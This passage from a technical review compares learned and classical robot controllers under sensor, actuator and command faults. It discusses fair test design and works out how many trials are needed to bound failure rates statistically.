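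Some controllers avoid a sensor problem by not combining readings. *Generalizing deep reinforcement learning across cable-driven parallel robot configurations with actuator-level policies* (Bouaouda, Boutayeb and colleagues, 2026) studies robots that move a platform by winding several cables in and out. Most classical controllers for these robots need the platform's position. If no sensor measures it, they calculate it from all the cable lengths, so one wrong length can disturb the commands to every motor.

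Bouaouda and colleagues trained a policy that controls one motor at a time. A program converts the platform's desired position into a target length for each cable. Each motor's policy receives only its own cable's target length and recent lengths, and the motor's current. A wrong length reading therefore directly affects only one motor.

In the paper's comparison table, this method has a tick for "error in position estimation" and the classical controller has a cross. The tick is based on the argument above, since the researchers did not test either controller with a faulty length sensor. On a real eight-cable robot with no deliberate fault, the new policy kept the platform within 4 centimetres of its path.

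The advantage also comes from controlling each cable separately, which doesn't require learning. In an appendix, Bouaouda and colleagues derive a classical formula for a single cable to show that a suitable rule exists for the network to learn. A robot that used that formula to control each motor would have the same protection.

The protection is also incomplete. If a sensor reports a cable as 10 centimetres longer than it is, the motor winds in 10 centimetres too much unless something stops it. The other motors hold their cables at the correct lengths, so the cables pull against each other. A separate monitor could detect this because eight lengths determine only three coordinates, which leaves five measurements as cross-checks. A controller that never combines the lengths can't use these checks.

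### Faults in motors and command signals

Many comparisons of "fault-tolerant" controllers test faults in actuators, the motors and valves that carry out commands. A robot with a weak motor and working sensors can still measure that it is off course and correct its movement. If a sensor gives a false reading, the robot makes the wrong correction. A controller's success with a broken actuator is therefore weak evidence that it can handle a broken sensor.

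Wafi (2026), in *On the Comparison of Reinforcement Learning and Adaptive Control for Linear Systems*, compared a reinforcement-learning policy with an adaptive controller, which keeps adjusting its own gain during operation. Both were tested on a simulated unstable plant. Without control, the plant's oscillations grow by about 22% per step, and by 41% after a change partway through the run. The network delivered every sensor reading but lost up to 15%, up to 30% and more than 50% of commands in separate tests.

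The learned policy reacted faster and oscillated less under its training conditions, but the adaptive controller coped better with lost commands. The adaptive controller had several advantages in the tests. After each step, it received a message confirming whether the command had arrived, and it skipped its gain update if the command was lost. The learned policy received no such message. Wafi had trained it on the original plant, starting at the target, and then tested it from other starting points.

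Wafi also tested larger changes in the plant on a scale from 1 to 20. The learned policy kept the plant stable only at settings 1 and 2, while the adaptive controller did so up to setting 18. These limits apply to changes in the plant, not to packet loss.

*Quadrotor Morpho-Transition* (Mandralis, Murray and Gharib, 2025) compares a learned policy with model predictive control (MPC) on a drone that folds its rotors in mid-air and lands on its wheels. In simulation, the four rotors produced 80%, 90%, 85% and 110% of their normal thrust, and the drone was pushed sideways. The learned policy recovered from many of the pushes, whereas MPC failed in almost all tests. The policy had been trained with thrust changes of up to 20%, but always the same change in all four rotors.

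MPC had no information about the weak rotors. Mandralis and colleagues expect that MPC would do much better with an estimate of the fault. Many industrial MPC products include a simple version of such an estimate, the disturbance estimate.

On the real robot, delayed sensor readings were a bigger problem for the learned policy than for model predictive control (MPC). The learned policy could fly the robot only after training that included a 20-millisecond sensor delay and the motors' slow response, while MPC worked without a model of either. In the landings that Mandralis and colleagues present as representative, the learned policy touched down at 0.5 metres per second and MPC at 1.0, but the learned policy rolled from side to side more on the way down.

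The closest test on an industrial type of arm also involved an actuator fault. In *Adaptive Compensation for Robotic Joint Failures Using Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Pham, Aikins and colleagues trained a policy to open a drawer with a simulated seven-joint Franka arm while one joint was not working for all or part of the time. The policy succeeded in 98% of trials without a fault and 96% with a permanently broken joint. When the joint failed at the start and recovered halfway through, success fell to 82% and the average time rose from 3.5 to 8.0 seconds.

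The classical method calculated joint angles for a fixed path to the drawer. With the third joint locked, the hand could not follow that path. But an arm with six working joints can often reach the same place another way, so a classical planner that knew about the fault could have searched for a different path. The two methods also had different tasks, because the learned policy could use any movement that opened the drawer.

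### What a fair comparison needs

For each comparison that tested controllers under a fault, the table shows whether the learned controller had encountered that fault in training, what help the classical controller had, and whether the researchers measured physical effects as well as success.

| Comparison | Fault | In training? | Help for the classical controller | Physical effects measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
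| Ahmed and colleagues | Tank leak, sensor noise | Leak included in the model | Correct model of the leak, no noise filter described | Fuel imbalance |
| Jamwal and Chebrolu | Sensor noise | No | No noise filter described | Crashes |
| Wafi | Lost commands | No | Confirmation messages | None |
| Mandralis and colleagues | Weak rotors | Only equal changes in all rotors | None | Landing speed |
| Pham and colleagues | Broken joint | Yes | None | None |

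Only the first two tests involve faulty readings, and in both the classical controller apparently received noisy readings without any filtering. The learned controllers may therefore have done better in those tests partly because they used a filtered signal.

The controllers should also have the same goal. Agyei, Sarhadi and Polani (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control*, trained four types of learned controller to minimise the cost for which they had designed the classical one:

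J = ∫(xᵀQx + uᵀRu) dt

The vector x contains the plant's state and the accumulated tracking error, u is the command, and Q and R set the weights on errors and control effort. One of the researchers' four test problems is a plant that first moves the wrong way after a command, as the water level in a boiler can. The tests include delays, measurement noise and outside disturbances. The researchers assess every controller on tracking accuracy, control effort and robustness. They argue that even perfect tracking has limited practical value if it takes excessive effort or leaves the controller sensitive to uncertainties.

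Learned and classical controllers can also share the same fault handling. Wafi (2026), in *Learning-Oriented Fault-Tolerant Control for UAVs with Time-Varying Fault Estimation*, simulated a drone with an observer that estimates the error in each faulty sensor and subtracts it from the reading. PID loops and a learned policy control the drone together, using the corrected readings. Wafi compared the drone's flight with and without the correction. Comparing the controllers themselves would require running PID and the learned policy separately on the same sensor fault, both with the observer and then both without it.

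Factory trials may not even test learned and classical controllers on the same task. In *Industrial Dexterity Benchmark*, He, Laufer and colleagues (2026) trained an arm to unplug a data-centre cable, clean its connector and plug it back in. The best policy had a combined success rate of 76% for grasping and insertion, compared with 36% for a policy with a single camera. They conclude that the right learned policy can outperform classical vision and control, but their results can't support a direct comparison because the classical system used another arm to insert different connectors on a different test board. Neither system's trials included a deliberate sensor fault.

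Success rates can also hide damage, as the frozen-camera tests on VLAs showed. *Learning Hybrid-Control Policies for High-Precision In-Contact Manipulation Under Uncertainty* (2026) counts breakages separately when learned policies insert a peg into a hole. The reported position of the hole was wrong by up to 7.5 millimetres, similar to the error from a knocked camera mount. Larger errors reduced success but hardly changed the breakage rate. Policies that controlled both force and position caused breakages less than half as often as those that controlled position alone. A factory would need both the success rate and the breakage rate to choose between two controllers, because a broken part may cost far more than a missed insertion.

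### How many trials are enough

Suppose a controller survives a sensor fault in all of n independent trials. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with it at 95% confidence is the one for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 30 trials without a failure, p is 9.5%. The controller may therefore still fail almost once in ten times. Showing that the failure rate is below 1% takes 299 trials without a failure, and more if any failures occur:

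| Failures observed | Trials needed to show a rate below 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |

These numbers apply to one fault under one set of conditions. A cell with two cameras, each of which can go black or freeze before or after the grasp, has eight cases and needs about 2,400 trials. Those trials would take 106 hours at 159 seconds per cycle, the pace of the cable-soldering robot in Pohang, even if nothing broke.

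Large differences between controllers take fewer trials to detect than small ones. If the 76% and 36% figures in He and colleagues' cable test are each based on 48 trials, their 95% confidence intervals are roughly 62 to 86% and 24 to 50%, which don't overlap. But an experimenter needs about 430 trials per controller for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 90% and 95%.

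Pairing the trials can reduce the number needed. In each pair, both controllers start from the same state and meet the same fault at the same moment. The experimenter then counts the pairs in which only one controller fails. If the controllers are equally good and there are ten such pairs, the probability of a split of nine to one or worse, in either direction, is about 2%.

Thousands of simulated trials of one trained policy do not show how much the next training run might differ. In the ball-balancing study, the success rate of policies with the same design and inputs had a standard deviation of up to 18 percentage points between training runs. The number of training runs therefore limits what a comparison can show about a training method. If all five training runs produce a good policy, up to 45% of future runs could still produce a bad one, at 95% confidence.
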